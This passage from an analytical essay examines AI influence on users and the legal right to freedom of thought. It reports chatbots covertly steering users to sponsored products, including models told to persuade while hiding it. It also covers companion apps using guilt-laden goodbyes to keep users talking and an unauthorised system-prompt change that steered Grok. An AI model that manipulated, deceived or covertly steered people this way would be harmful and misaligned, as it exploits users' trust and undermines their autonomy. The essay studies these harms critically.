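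Chinese rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so the omissions were very probably deliberate, though it isn't clear from the rules who at DeepSeek decided what. Users will notice that something is missing if they ask about a famous event and get a refusal, but if they ask about an obscure one and get a thin answer, they may conclude that there is little to know. Companies that build products on DeepSeek's downloadable models can also inherit the omissions without having chosen them.

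The steering of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company announced stricter internal checks and began to publish Grok's prompts.

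Users noticed the change within hours because it was clumsy. If Grok had raised the claims only when someone asked about South African farms, they would have looked like part of an ordinary answer. An instruction discovered in February 2025 was harder to notice because it affected few questions. It directed Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found it because Grok displayed its instructions when asked, and an xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

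Known cases are therefore a biased sample, since they include only those that failed to stay hidden. They show that one person with access can redirect a chatbot used by millions, but not how often this happens. Publishing a chatbot's prompts makes such redirection harder, provided the published prompts are the ones in use.

### Experiments with paid recommendations

Advertisers also have reason to want their products in AI answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on the effects of such placement. In total, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five recent models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

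| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these people account for most of the zeros. Only 22 per cent of participants who used the openly pushy chatbot reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

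Concealment again weakened the steering, roughly halving the gain over chance from 41 percentage points to 21. Even so, 21 extra sales per 100 customers would be worth a great deal to a bookseller. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

The harm to these participants was small. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were presumably about as good as the rest. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, which means roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their book changed their mind.

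People may notice cruder advertising more easily. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers inserted personalised ads into a chatbot's replies, and many participants detected them because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they knew. More of them tried to question or remove the ads by typing to the chatbot than by clicking the disclosure link. In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many participants in research on such ads said the AI had affected their decisions.

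An operator would often want to promote products that are worse for the customer, and most models seem willing to help. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such conflicts of interest. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product almost twice as expensive as the alternative 83 per cent of the time, and GPT 5.1 brought up sponsored options that disrupted a purchase 94 per cent of the time. These figures do not measure whether customers would buy the sponsored products.

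*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated part of that work, found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short request for a table. But only a user who already suspects something has a reason to ask, and the same model decides which products and prices to include.

Labelling an ad may also fail to stop it from influencing the model. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of replies that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent. If the ad does not appear in the answer, a patient sees only the recommendation. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a survey of public servers that supply tools and data to AI agents, found that some of them serve ads, so paid content can already reach AI systems.

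### Advertising in chatbots today

OpenAI says that ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, has so far kept ads separate from its answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the first ads in February, for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. The company promised that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and set them apart, and that advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the trade group NAI, shows an example from May. A user asked for the best self-driving cars, and a Volkswagen ad appeared below the reply, above a notice that ads do not influence the answers.

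ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has a strong incentive to find ads that earn more.

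OpenAI has already changed some of its original limits on ads. In February it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health or politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. Not every change loosened the limits. The February test could use a person's past chats to choose ads, but *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version that used only the current topic.

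In the book experiment, the chatbot's words mattered a great deal and the placement of sponsored items hardly at all. If that holds elsewhere, the promise to keep answers independent protects users far more than the label does, but outsiders have few ways to verify that promise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for selecting ads, which makes the promise technically plausible, but the description comes from OpenAI.

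Newer formats bring the AI's text and the ad closer together. In May, Google announced that it was testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, that contain an "independent AI explainer" of the product written by its Gemini model. The label "Sponsored" covers the whole ad. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that by late October Google was extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots paid for by businesses, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. These formats are all disclosed, so they are not hidden steering. However, they most resemble the persuasive chatbot with labels in the book experiment, which did almost as well as the one without labels.

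### The intention economy

Chaudhary and Penn's paper, which Amnesty International cites as evidence of manipulation, describes where this business could lead. Websites have long sold their users' attention to advertisers. In what Chaudhary and Penn call an intention economy, companies would sell information about people's plans and the chance to change them. After someone complains of overwork, an assistant might suggest a particular film because a cinema chain had paid for the suggestion, perhaps before the person had thought of going out.

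The paper's examples show that companies want their systems to infer people's intentions. OpenAI asked for data that expressed human intention. Apple released software that lets its assistant, Siri, carry out and anticipate actions in other companies' apps. Researchers at Meta published a collection of images labelled with the motives for posting them, and built a program that inferred other players' plans in the board game Diplomacy. Any useful assistant has to infer intentions to some extent, since it cannot book a flight without working out where the customer wants to go. None of the examples is a market in which someone sells such inferences, and the paper's warnings about elections and the press are forecasts.

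Advertising in ChatGPT has since fulfilled part of the forecast. OpenAI tells advertisers that people often use ChatGPT when they are "working toward a decision", and a language model uses the conversation to suggest suitable ads. Businesses are paying to reach people as they express an intention, but they buy only a labelled space next to the answer and do not receive the conversation. There is no public evidence that they can pay to change the answer or bid on a prediction of what a particular person will want next month.

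### Deliberate steering, accidental bias and learned tactics

A slanted answer does not show that anyone meant to slant it. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models for political bias with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests, made by combining 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real conversations. On a subset of 20 issues, every model was closer to the views of Democratic voters in the United States than to those of Republican voters. The text on the web, raters' tastes and a company's guidelines on tone could each have contributed to this without anyone planning it.

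Accidental bias can still influence people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an algorithm's verdict. The algorithm had learned from human judgements that leaned slightly towards "sad", and it had exaggerated that bias. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer 33 per cent of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. The slanted suggestions in Jakesch's experiment would presumably have had the same effect if the slant had arisen accidentally in training. Intent still matters for blame and for remedies, because an operator who did not know about a bias may be glad to remove it.

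Tactics that keep people talking are harder to classify. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. In about four in ten cases, the companion responded with what the researchers class as emotional manipulation. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. In experiments with human participants, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as neutral replies did. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

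An investigator cannot tell from the replies alone where the tactics came from. The company may have written them into the companion's instructions, or the model may have learned them from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. The company may also have trained the model to prolong conversations. Clinging farewells could then emerge because they kept users talking, much as flattery can emerge from training on users' ratings. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need the instructions, the training goals and the results of the company's own tests. Those records could also show whether the company knew that guilt-inducing farewells kept lonely users online and left them in place for that reason.

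## What the right to freedom of thought protects

A slanted chatbot can mislead people or cost them money without violating their freedom of thought. Whether it violates the right depends on what the right covers, which lawyers have only recently begun to work out, although the right has been in the main human rights texts since 1948.

### The treaty texts

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 18 gives everyone the right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion", but the Declaration is not a treaty. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) made much of the Declaration binding on the states that have ratified the Covenant. China, whose rules very probably explain DeepSeek's omissions, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

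Article 18 of the Covenant repeats the Declaration's phrase and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. States may limit only the freedom to manifest a religion or belief, and only through laws necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. Article 19 similarly lets everyone hold opinions without interference but allows states to restrict their expression for a few listed purposes.

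Lawyers call inner thought, conscience and opinion the forum internum, and their outward expression the forum externum. Suppose a man decides, after long conversations with a chatbot, that his country should abolish its monarchy. His government may never punish him for thinking so. If he gathers a crowd that blocks the road to a hospital, the government may stop him, provided the law allows it and stopping him is necessary.

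According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), freedom of thought covers "all matters", not only religion, and states may not limit it at all. Nor may anyone force people to reveal their thoughts. Article 4 of the Covenant lists Article 18, which protects freedom of thought, among the provisions that states may not suspend even in an emergency. Article 4 does not list Article 19, but the Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) extends the same protection to the right to hold opinions, on the ground that suspending it could never become necessary. The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Its comments do not bind states, but lawyers give them great weight.

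Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so any interference with it is unlawful, however good the state's reasons. With a qualified right, such as privacy, a court that finds an interference then asks whether the state can justify it. For example, police with a warrant may lawfully read a suspect's messages.

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, makes the same division between inner belief and its manifestation. People can enforce it by taking their government to the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention's text offers less protection in emergencies than the Covenant's, because it does not list Article 9 among the rights that states may never suspend. But it also requires states to respect their other treaties in an emergency, so a state that has ratified the Covenant still may not suspend freedom of thought.

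These treaties bind states, but most chatbots belong to companies. xAI could not have breached the Covenant when someone rewrote Grok's instructions, because it is not a party to it. But a state might breach it by failing to act. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from private persons or companies that would impair their freedom of opinion, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties, and that extent is unsettled.

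### Why there are so few cases

*Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the UN to describe the right in full. Ahmed Shaheed wrote it as the UN's special rapporteur, or independent expert, on freedom of religion or belief. More than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz told Shaheed that it was "the only human right without any real application".

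The drafters of the Declaration did not define thought. They had in mind the persecution of free thinkers, scientists and dissidents, and one of them, René Cassin, called freedom of thought the origin of all other rights. Some scholars believe that the drafters left the term vague so that its meaning could develop with science. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), offers the simpler explanation that the protection seemed too self-evident to need a definition. It may also have seemed unnecessary, since governments could burn books and jail writers but had no obvious way to interfere with thought itself.

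Courts have usually decided freedom of thought cases on other grounds. In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), Catalan police had handed suspected members of a sect over to their families, who kept them in a hotel for ten days of "deprogramming". This was plainly an attempt to change what they thought, but the Strasbourg court found a violation of their right to liberty and saw no need to rule on freedom of thought. The Human Rights Committee has twice done much the same after finding a violation of freedom of expression. Judges are probably more cautious because the right is absolute, so they cannot find an interference with thought and then excuse it as reasonable.

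Shaheed identifies one possible exception in the Committee's work, *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003). South Korea had offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced their political views. Yong-Joo Kang refused and spent 13 years in solitary confinement. The Committee found violations of Articles 18 and 19, but tied both to discrimination on the basis of political opinion, so even this case gives little guidance on freedom of thought on its own.

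In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions. Shaheed reads the ruling as holding that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, threatened "ideological freedom". Scholars treat that Spanish principle as a combination of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion. However, the judgment rested mainly on data protection, and the court did not have to decide whether any voter's thoughts had changed.

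### Kokkinakis and Larissis

The European Court of Human Rights has discussed influence on belief most in cases about religious conversion, and the leading case is *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). Greek courts had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, of proselytism after he discussed religion with the wife of an Orthodox cantor. Law and Pluralism's *Kokkinakis v. Greece*, a summary of the judgment, stresses that freedom to manifest a religion includes in principle the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because without that right the freedom to change religion would mean little.

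The 1938 Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs by fraud or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need or naivety, among other means. Replacing "religious" with "political" would make it close to a ban on exploiting uncritical trust in a chatbot. But the authorities had arrested Kokkinakis more than 60 times for proselytism, which shows how a government can use such a law against an unpopular minority.

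The court found a violation of Article 9 by six votes to three because, as The Independent reported, the Greek courts had not established enough facts to show that the proselytism was improper. It did not reject the law itself, and states may still punish improper methods. The judgment's examples of these include pressure on people in distress, violence and brainwashing. *ECHR Jurisprudence on Some Sect Cult Issues* (Van Ruiten and Fautré, 2013) adds the conversion of a person of unsound mind. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti wrote separately that trying to make converts is not in itself an attack on anyone's freedom, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database.

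*Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998) shows how much the relationship between the speaker and the listener matters. Three Pentecostal air force officers had tried to convert airmen under their command and several civilians. The court upheld the convictions concerning the airmen, reasoning that a subordinate may find it hard to walk away from a conversation with an officer or to reject what he says. It found that the convictions concerning the civilians violated the officers' rights. One civilian was in distress over the breakdown of her marriage, but the court took the fact that she later managed to leave the church as a sign that the officers had not put improper pressure on her.

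In both cases, the persuader was challenging a conviction, and the listener's freedom mattered only as a reason for limiting the persuader's. Neither judgment therefore establishes that a listener could win a case by claiming that someone had manipulated their thoughts.

### Shaheed's four attributes

With so little case law, Shaheed also drew on scholarship and on consultations with lawyers, scientists, religious groups and companies. He proposes four possible attributes of the right:

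1. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts.
2. Nobody may punish people for their thoughts.
3. Nobody may alter people's thoughts by impermissible means.
4. States must create an environment that enables free thought.

The ban on forced disclosure would protect a user whom the police ordered to state their religion. It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that infers the user's religion from months of questions about fasting and prayer times, since the company has only guessed. But if a government detained the user because of that guess, it would be punishing a thought, and in Shaheed's view this could violate the right even if the guess was wrong.

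Shaheed divides impermissible alteration into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion uses force or threats, as when a state makes medical care depend on conversion. Modification changes the brain directly, for instance through drugs or electrical stimulation. Manipulation controls a person's psychological processes. A chatbot cannot stimulate anyone's brain directly and seldom threatens its users, so manipulation matters most here. It also has the weakest legal basis. Shaheed bases it on "a growing body of legal scholarship" rather than on a ruling, and suggests judging each case by factors such as consent and concealment. The Covenant's drafters did not want even the ban on coercion to cover moral or intellectual persuasion.

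The duty to create an enabling environment is the attribute most relevant to critical reasoning. Humanist groups told Shaheed that critical thinking is a skill people must have the chance to learn, and a former Strasbourg judge has argued that ill-informed people cannot think freely. If they are right, a state might owe its citizens good schools, independent media and access to information. But Shaheed notes that nobody knows exactly what the duty would require, and that some experts do not regard it as part of this right. Others fear that a government with the power to define the ideal conditions for thought would use that power to justify propaganda and control of the media. This dispute may matter less in practice because states already have duties about education and access to information under other rights.

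Children may get more protection. In 2021 the UN committee on children's rights called on states to identify and ban digital practices that manipulate children's thinking or otherwise intrude on it. Its examples include automated systems that influence children's behaviour or emotions, which could include a companion app that makes a 12-year-old feel guilty for saying goodbye.

### Alegre's three elements and failed attempts

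Susie Alegre, a British human rights lawyer and the author of *Freedom to Think* (2022), divides the right into three elements: keeping one's thoughts private, not having them manipulated and not being penalised for them. These correspond roughly to Shaheed's first three attributes. Alegre also believes that states must protect people from interference by others, but she treats this as a duty to secure the three elements rather than as a fourth element. Unlike hers, Shaheed's scheme could make a state responsible for poor conditions for thinking even when nobody has manipulated anyone.

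Alegre's account also suggests that an attempt at manipulation can violate the right even if it fails. She points out that many countries banned subliminal advertising, which shows messages too briefly for viewers to notice, without waiting to learn whether it worked.

The Human Rights Committee has taken a similar position on coercion. Its general comment on Article 19 prohibits "any form of effort to coerce" an opinion, and Kang won his case although he never gave in. But coercion harms people even when it fails, as Kang's 13 years in solitary confinement harmed him. A hidden slant that changes nobody's mind may do its targets little harm, so the argument that failed manipulation also violates the right needs a different basis.

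One good reason not to require proof that an influence changed someone's mind is that individuals could almost never provide it. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, an AI assistant slanted in favour of social media raised the share of people with a good opinion of it from 35 to 45 per cent. If the assistant pushed nobody the other way, about ten of every 45 people with that opinion held it because of the slant. Each of the 45 could claim only a 22 per cent chance of being one of the ten, far below the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. A right that required such proof would protect almost nobody from subtle influence, even when researchers had shown that the influence worked on average.

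Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so nothing can justify interfering with it. A rule against failed attempts at manipulation would therefore need to define manipulation narrowly. Otherwise, even misleading advertisements that everyone ignored would violate the right.

### What counts as a thought

The drafters' silence leaves room for disagreement about what thought is. Alegre and a small group of other scholars have done much to revive the debate. Bublitz has written on freedom of thought in the age of neuroscience and, with Reinhard Merkel, argued for a human right to mental self-determination. Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist, has proposed that the right's purpose should be to secure mental autonomy. Patrick O'Callaghan and Bethany Shiner edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2025), to which Bublitz and the legal scholar Sjors Ligthart contributed.

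Commentators disagree about whether the right covers feelings. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany limits thought to products of the mind with rich or substantive content, which excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they incline people towards one conclusion over another. Alegre goes further and includes emotional states among the things the right protects. The choice of definition would matter for companion apps that respond to a user's goodbye by appealing to guilt. Such a reply may not change any of the user's opinions, so under Farahany's definition it might not interfere with freedom of thought.

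McCarthy-Jones wants the law to begin with the mental processes that make autonomy possible, including control over one's attention. An app designed to hold a user's attention for hours could then raise an issue under the right to freedom of thought, even if the user's beliefs stayed the same.

The scope of the right also depends on whether thought has to be deliberate. Shaheed mentions the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. If the right covered only slow thinking, planting an answer that a user accepted without reflection would not interfere with any protected thought. The people most exposed to manipulation would then have the least protection. The right to hold opinions without interference might fill part of the gap, since the user still ends up with an opinion.

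The few relevant European decisions favour a broad reading. According to Shaheed, thoughts under these decisions can include the intention to vote for a party and the choice of a child's name. But a broad definition of thought is workable only if few influences count as interference. If every preference were a thought and every influence an interference, an advertising jingle would be a violation that nothing could justify.

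The hardest question is whether the right protects the outside aids that many people use to think, such as diaries, web searches and, increasingly, chatbots. Canada's Supreme Court has observed that thoughts often take shape only when people express them. McCarthy-Jones has argued that diaries and internet searches can be part of thinking and should therefore have absolute protection. By that reasoning, many conversations with chatbots should have it too.

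If conversations with a chatbot counted as thought, no court could order their disclosure, however serious the crime. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to plan a burglary and then carries it out. The police can get a warrant for the conversation if it is expression or private correspondence, but not if it is thought. Shaheed warns of such complications for the justice system and notes that the right to privacy already gives diaries and search histories qualified protection.

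A compromise would give absolute protection to only some cases of mental privacy. ODIHR draws on a chapter by Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol for criteria that could separate these from cases where ordinary privacy rights are enough. The criteria include how severe the interference is and how much the person has at stake, so a record of someone's sexual orientation or religious beliefs might qualify, while a shopping list would not. However, applying them brings back some of the weighing that an absolute right is supposed to exclude.

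### The OSCE brief on AI

ODIHR's *Think Again* applies these ideas to AI. It adopts Shaheed's four attributes but objects to treating thought purely as an inner sanctum, because that makes it sound passive. It describes thinking as something people do with others and with the information around them, and opinion as one of its provisional results. On this view, changes in what people can read and whom they can talk to may affect freedom of thought before anyone tries to change a particular belief.

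ODIHR gives language as one example. Generative AI systems learn from text in a limited number of languages and then fill the internet with more text in those languages. ODIHR regards native languages as part of how people organise their thoughts, and fears that worldviews AI does not represent could disappear. How serious this would be for thought itself depends partly on whether language shapes thought. Shaheed notes that some linguists believe it does, while others consider it only a means of expressing thoughts that people would have anyway. ODIHR also reports that people have used AI to preserve endangered languages and revive lost ones.

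People also find it harder to question a result when they can't find out how an AI system produced it. Companies sometimes invoke intellectual property rights to avoid disclosing how a system works, and generative AI can be too complex to explain even with full access.

ODIHR links uncritical acceptance to the right most directly through automation bias. It states in its brief that people generally trust machines more than they trust other people and therefore accept AI output more easily. This claim, for which ODIHR cites a BBC article, is too general. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants reported more trust in an adviser when they believed a person had written its replies. The high rates of over-reliance in other experiments would have been better support, because they show that people follow wrong answers, without assuming that people prefer machines to humans.

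ODIHR concludes from automation bias that freedom of thought is "undermined" when people find it harder to verify and question AI output, especially if the consequences are serious. It gives the example of a doctor, who should understand the AI system and evaluate its output separately for each patient. Unlike Amnesty International's argument, this one does not depend on anyone manipulating the user, so an opaque diagnostic tool could undermine freedom of thought in this sense even if it was not designed to mislead.

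"Undermined" cannot simply mean "violated", because then every opaque system that people trusted too much would breach an absolute right, and no medical benefit could justify its use. The claim is more plausible if it rests on the state's duty to create an enabling environment, which ODIHR accepts more firmly than Shaheed does. A state could fulfil that duty in part by training doctors and schoolchildren to check AI answers, and nobody would have to prove that a company had interfered with their thoughts.

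## When influence through AI would violate the right

Nothing can justify interference with freedom of thought, so the legal argument is about what counts as interference. Courts have barely begun to settle that question for any technology.

### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Coercion, one of the three kinds of impermissible alteration that Shaheed describes, has no single definition in international law. National definitions generally require force or a threat, open or implied, that makes a person act against their will out of immediate and reasonable fear. The UN Human Rights Committee also counts restrictions on education, medical care, employment and public life as coercion. A coerced person knows about the pressure, because a threat only works if the person notices it.

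Modification changes the brain directly, without free and informed consent, and the victim may not notice it. Manipulation can also go unnoticed, but the victim still reads, believes and decides while someone else controls the process. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) says the difference between direct and indirect influence may prove crucial in deciding what violates the right, although its ethical and legal significance is disputed.

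Shaheed suggests four questions for identifying manipulation:

- Did the person freely consent to the influence, knowing what it was?
- Would a reasonable person have been aware of it?
- Did the influencer use greater power to promote one narrative and exclude others?
- Did the influence do harm, or was it meant to?

Some commentators think manipulation requires harm, while others think harm only makes it worse. On the second view, a health ministry's chatbot that secretly exaggerated the danger of a disease could violate the right even if it persuaded people to take a useful vaccine. How much each question matters also depends on the relationship. Parents always have more power than their children, so Shaheed suggests that their influence might count as manipulation only if it causes harm, but that unequal power might matter more when a company filters what children see online.

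### Amnesty International's coercion claim

Amnesty International concludes that manipulating users' intentions through predictive suggestions "may constitute coercion" under Article 18. But when it summarizes Shaheed's report earlier in the same briefing, it describes coercion as psychological influence that can involve force or an implied threat. A suggested phrase carries no threat, and a writer can ignore it without losing anything. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

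A wider reading has some support. The Covenant's drafting history suggests that the ban on coercion also covers some psychological pressure, and the Committee's examples show that pressure need not be violent. A welfare office that paid benefits only to people who completed lessons with a chatbot promoting the state religion would probably be coercing them. But the coercion would come from the threat to their income, and it would be the same if the lessons used a printed catechism. Predictive text involves no comparable penalty.

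Manipulation is therefore the better category, and Amnesty applies the term in the same sentence to repeated exposure to biased content that shapes users' beliefs without their awareness. But manipulation has a weaker legal basis, because Article 18 expressly forbids coercion and doesn't mention manipulation. Whether unintended influence counts as manipulation also depends on how the term is defined. In summarising Shaheed, Amnesty gives weight to whether a "malicious actor" exploits unequal power, but it concedes that predictive suggestion "may not be malicious". Shaheed's own discussion doesn't require malice.

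### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give the best-known account of online manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2018). They define manipulation as hidden influence, the "covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Defining manipulation as hidden influence explains why a campaign's chatbot seems less troubling than a supposedly neutral one that makes the same arguments. However, some manipulation seems to be done openly. When a companion app begs its user to stay, the user can see the plea, although the company's commercial reason for it may be hidden.

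A second account defines manipulation as bypassing or subverting reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, considers an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. This account fits subliminal advertising better than chatbots, which mostly influence people by giving them reasons. If a chatbot gives someone a true but selective list of a council candidate's votes, that person may reflect on it carefully and still reach the conclusion the chatbot's operator wanted. On this account, the operator manipulated the reader only if controlling the evidence counts as subverting the reader's reasoning. But an honest mistake also distorts the evidence, so the account needs a further condition, such as intent, to distinguish manipulation from error.

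Others focus on the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as grief, loneliness or extreme youth. The reasoning in *Larissis* relied partly on this, since the airmen's rank made it hard for them to walk away. Uncritical acceptance of AI answers is less clearly a vulnerability of this kind. Trusting a chatbot that is nearly always right can be sensible, and an operator who abuses that trust seems to betray the user more than exploit a weakness.

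Vulnerability is also hard to confine to particular groups. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) criticises laws that protect only "vulnerable groups". It cites research on conspiracy theories which indicates that people do not need particular personality traits to be open to manipulation. Vulnerability may be better understood as a situation, such as that of a healthy, educated adult who asks about an unfamiliar subject and has only one source to consult.

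The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. Manipulators want to influence someone, but helping that person see good reasons is not why they choose their method. They need not hide anything or wish anyone harm. This account suits AI systems that developers have optimised for results. A campaign would be careless in Klenk's sense if it used a chatbot post-trained for persuasion, like those in the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, without checking what the chatbot told voters, even if most of the claims were true.

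The drawback of this definition is its breadth. A charity that uses whichever photograph raises the most money is also careless in this sense, but hardly anyone would say it violates an absolute right. Philosophers want to explain what people mean by manipulation, which includes much that is trivial. A legal definition also has to identify the serious cases.

### A threshold of seriousness

*What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* (Ligthart, 2025), a reply to Christoph Bublitz, discusses two ways of limiting the right, one of which is to protect only important thoughts. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly said that freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". On Ligthart's reading, the right protects an intention to vote for a party but probably not a choice of socks.

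Bublitz objects that the court developed this formula mainly in cases about people acting on their beliefs, and such actions can affect others in a way that silent thoughts cannot. Ligthart answers that Article 9 of the European Convention mentions the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so "freedom of thought" in the formula must mean inner thought. But Ligthart concedes that the court has not applied the formula in a case about inner thought.

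The other way is to require a serious interference, and the two largely agree on this. Ligthart models this requirement on the ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the Convention. That ban is also absolute, but it applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. To assess severity, judges consider the treatment's effects, how the authorities carried it out, the victim's age and health, and the circumstances. Less severe treatment can still breach the right to private life, which states may limit for good reasons.

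Ligthart and van de Pol suggest adapting these criteria to thought. They wrote about brain technology in criminal justice, so applying their ideas to chatbots is an extension. Drawing on their chapter, ODIHR describes considerations that amount to five criteria:

- **Severity:** how significant the mental effects are, and how much the person has at stake.
- **Method:** how someone changed or revealed the thoughts, with brainwashing and indoctrination as extreme examples.
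- **Loss of control:** whether the method bypasses or undermines people's control over their own thoughts, and how much control they have afterwards.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the person is, for instance, a child, a prisoner or an employee under the influencer's power.
- **Context:** the circumstances in which the interference took place.

Judging how severe an interference is differs from weighing it against its benefits. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to find a child they hoped was still alive. The European Court of Human Rights found that this was inhuman treatment despite the officers' motive. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend severely manipulating its citizens' beliefs by showing that the new beliefs were better for them.

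### A four-step test

Shaheed's categories, the accounts of manipulation and the criteria of seriousness can be combined into a test, though no court has adopted one like it:

1. **Source.** Who caused the influence, and did they intend it or at least know about it?
2. **Means.** Was it coercion, modification or manipulation? If it was open argument or an honest mistake, the right was not violated.
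3. **Seriousness.** Did it affect an important thought, and was it serious enough by the five criteria?
4. **Responsibility.** Did a state do it, or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it? What should the companies involved have done?

Whether the influence served a good purpose is not part of the test. The table shows what the answer to the second question would be in four cases under each of the four accounts of manipulation.

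| Account | Honest error | Unintended bias | Undisclosed paid steering | Omissions ordered by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Probably not, as nobody targets the user | Yes | Yes for thin answers, no for open refusals |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | No, if this requires intent | Yes, if unintended effects count | Yes | Yes, if withholding evidence counts |
| Exploiting vulnerability | No | Probably not | Yes, if trust counts as a vulnerability | Yes, if users have few other sources |
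| Carelessness | No, if the operator tried to be accurate | Depends on why the company offers the suggestions | Yes | Yes |

**An honest error.** An airline's chatbot invents a refund rule, and a customer believes it without checking. The airline did not want anyone to believe the false rule, so the case fails at the second step. The customer's uncritical acceptance makes no difference, because a violation requires someone else to interfere with their thinking. If the airline learned of the error and left it in place to save money on refunds, this would become deception. Even then, a belief about an air fare would probably be too minor for this right, and the customer would do better to rely on consumer law.

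**Unintended bias.** A writing assistant makes suggestions that favour the death penalty because its training text did, and users' views shift, as they did in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The subject is important enough, and warnings did not reduce the shift in those experiments, which suggests some loss of control. But users can reject the suggestions, and a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale is modest. The case would probably fail at the third step even if unintended bias counts as manipulation.

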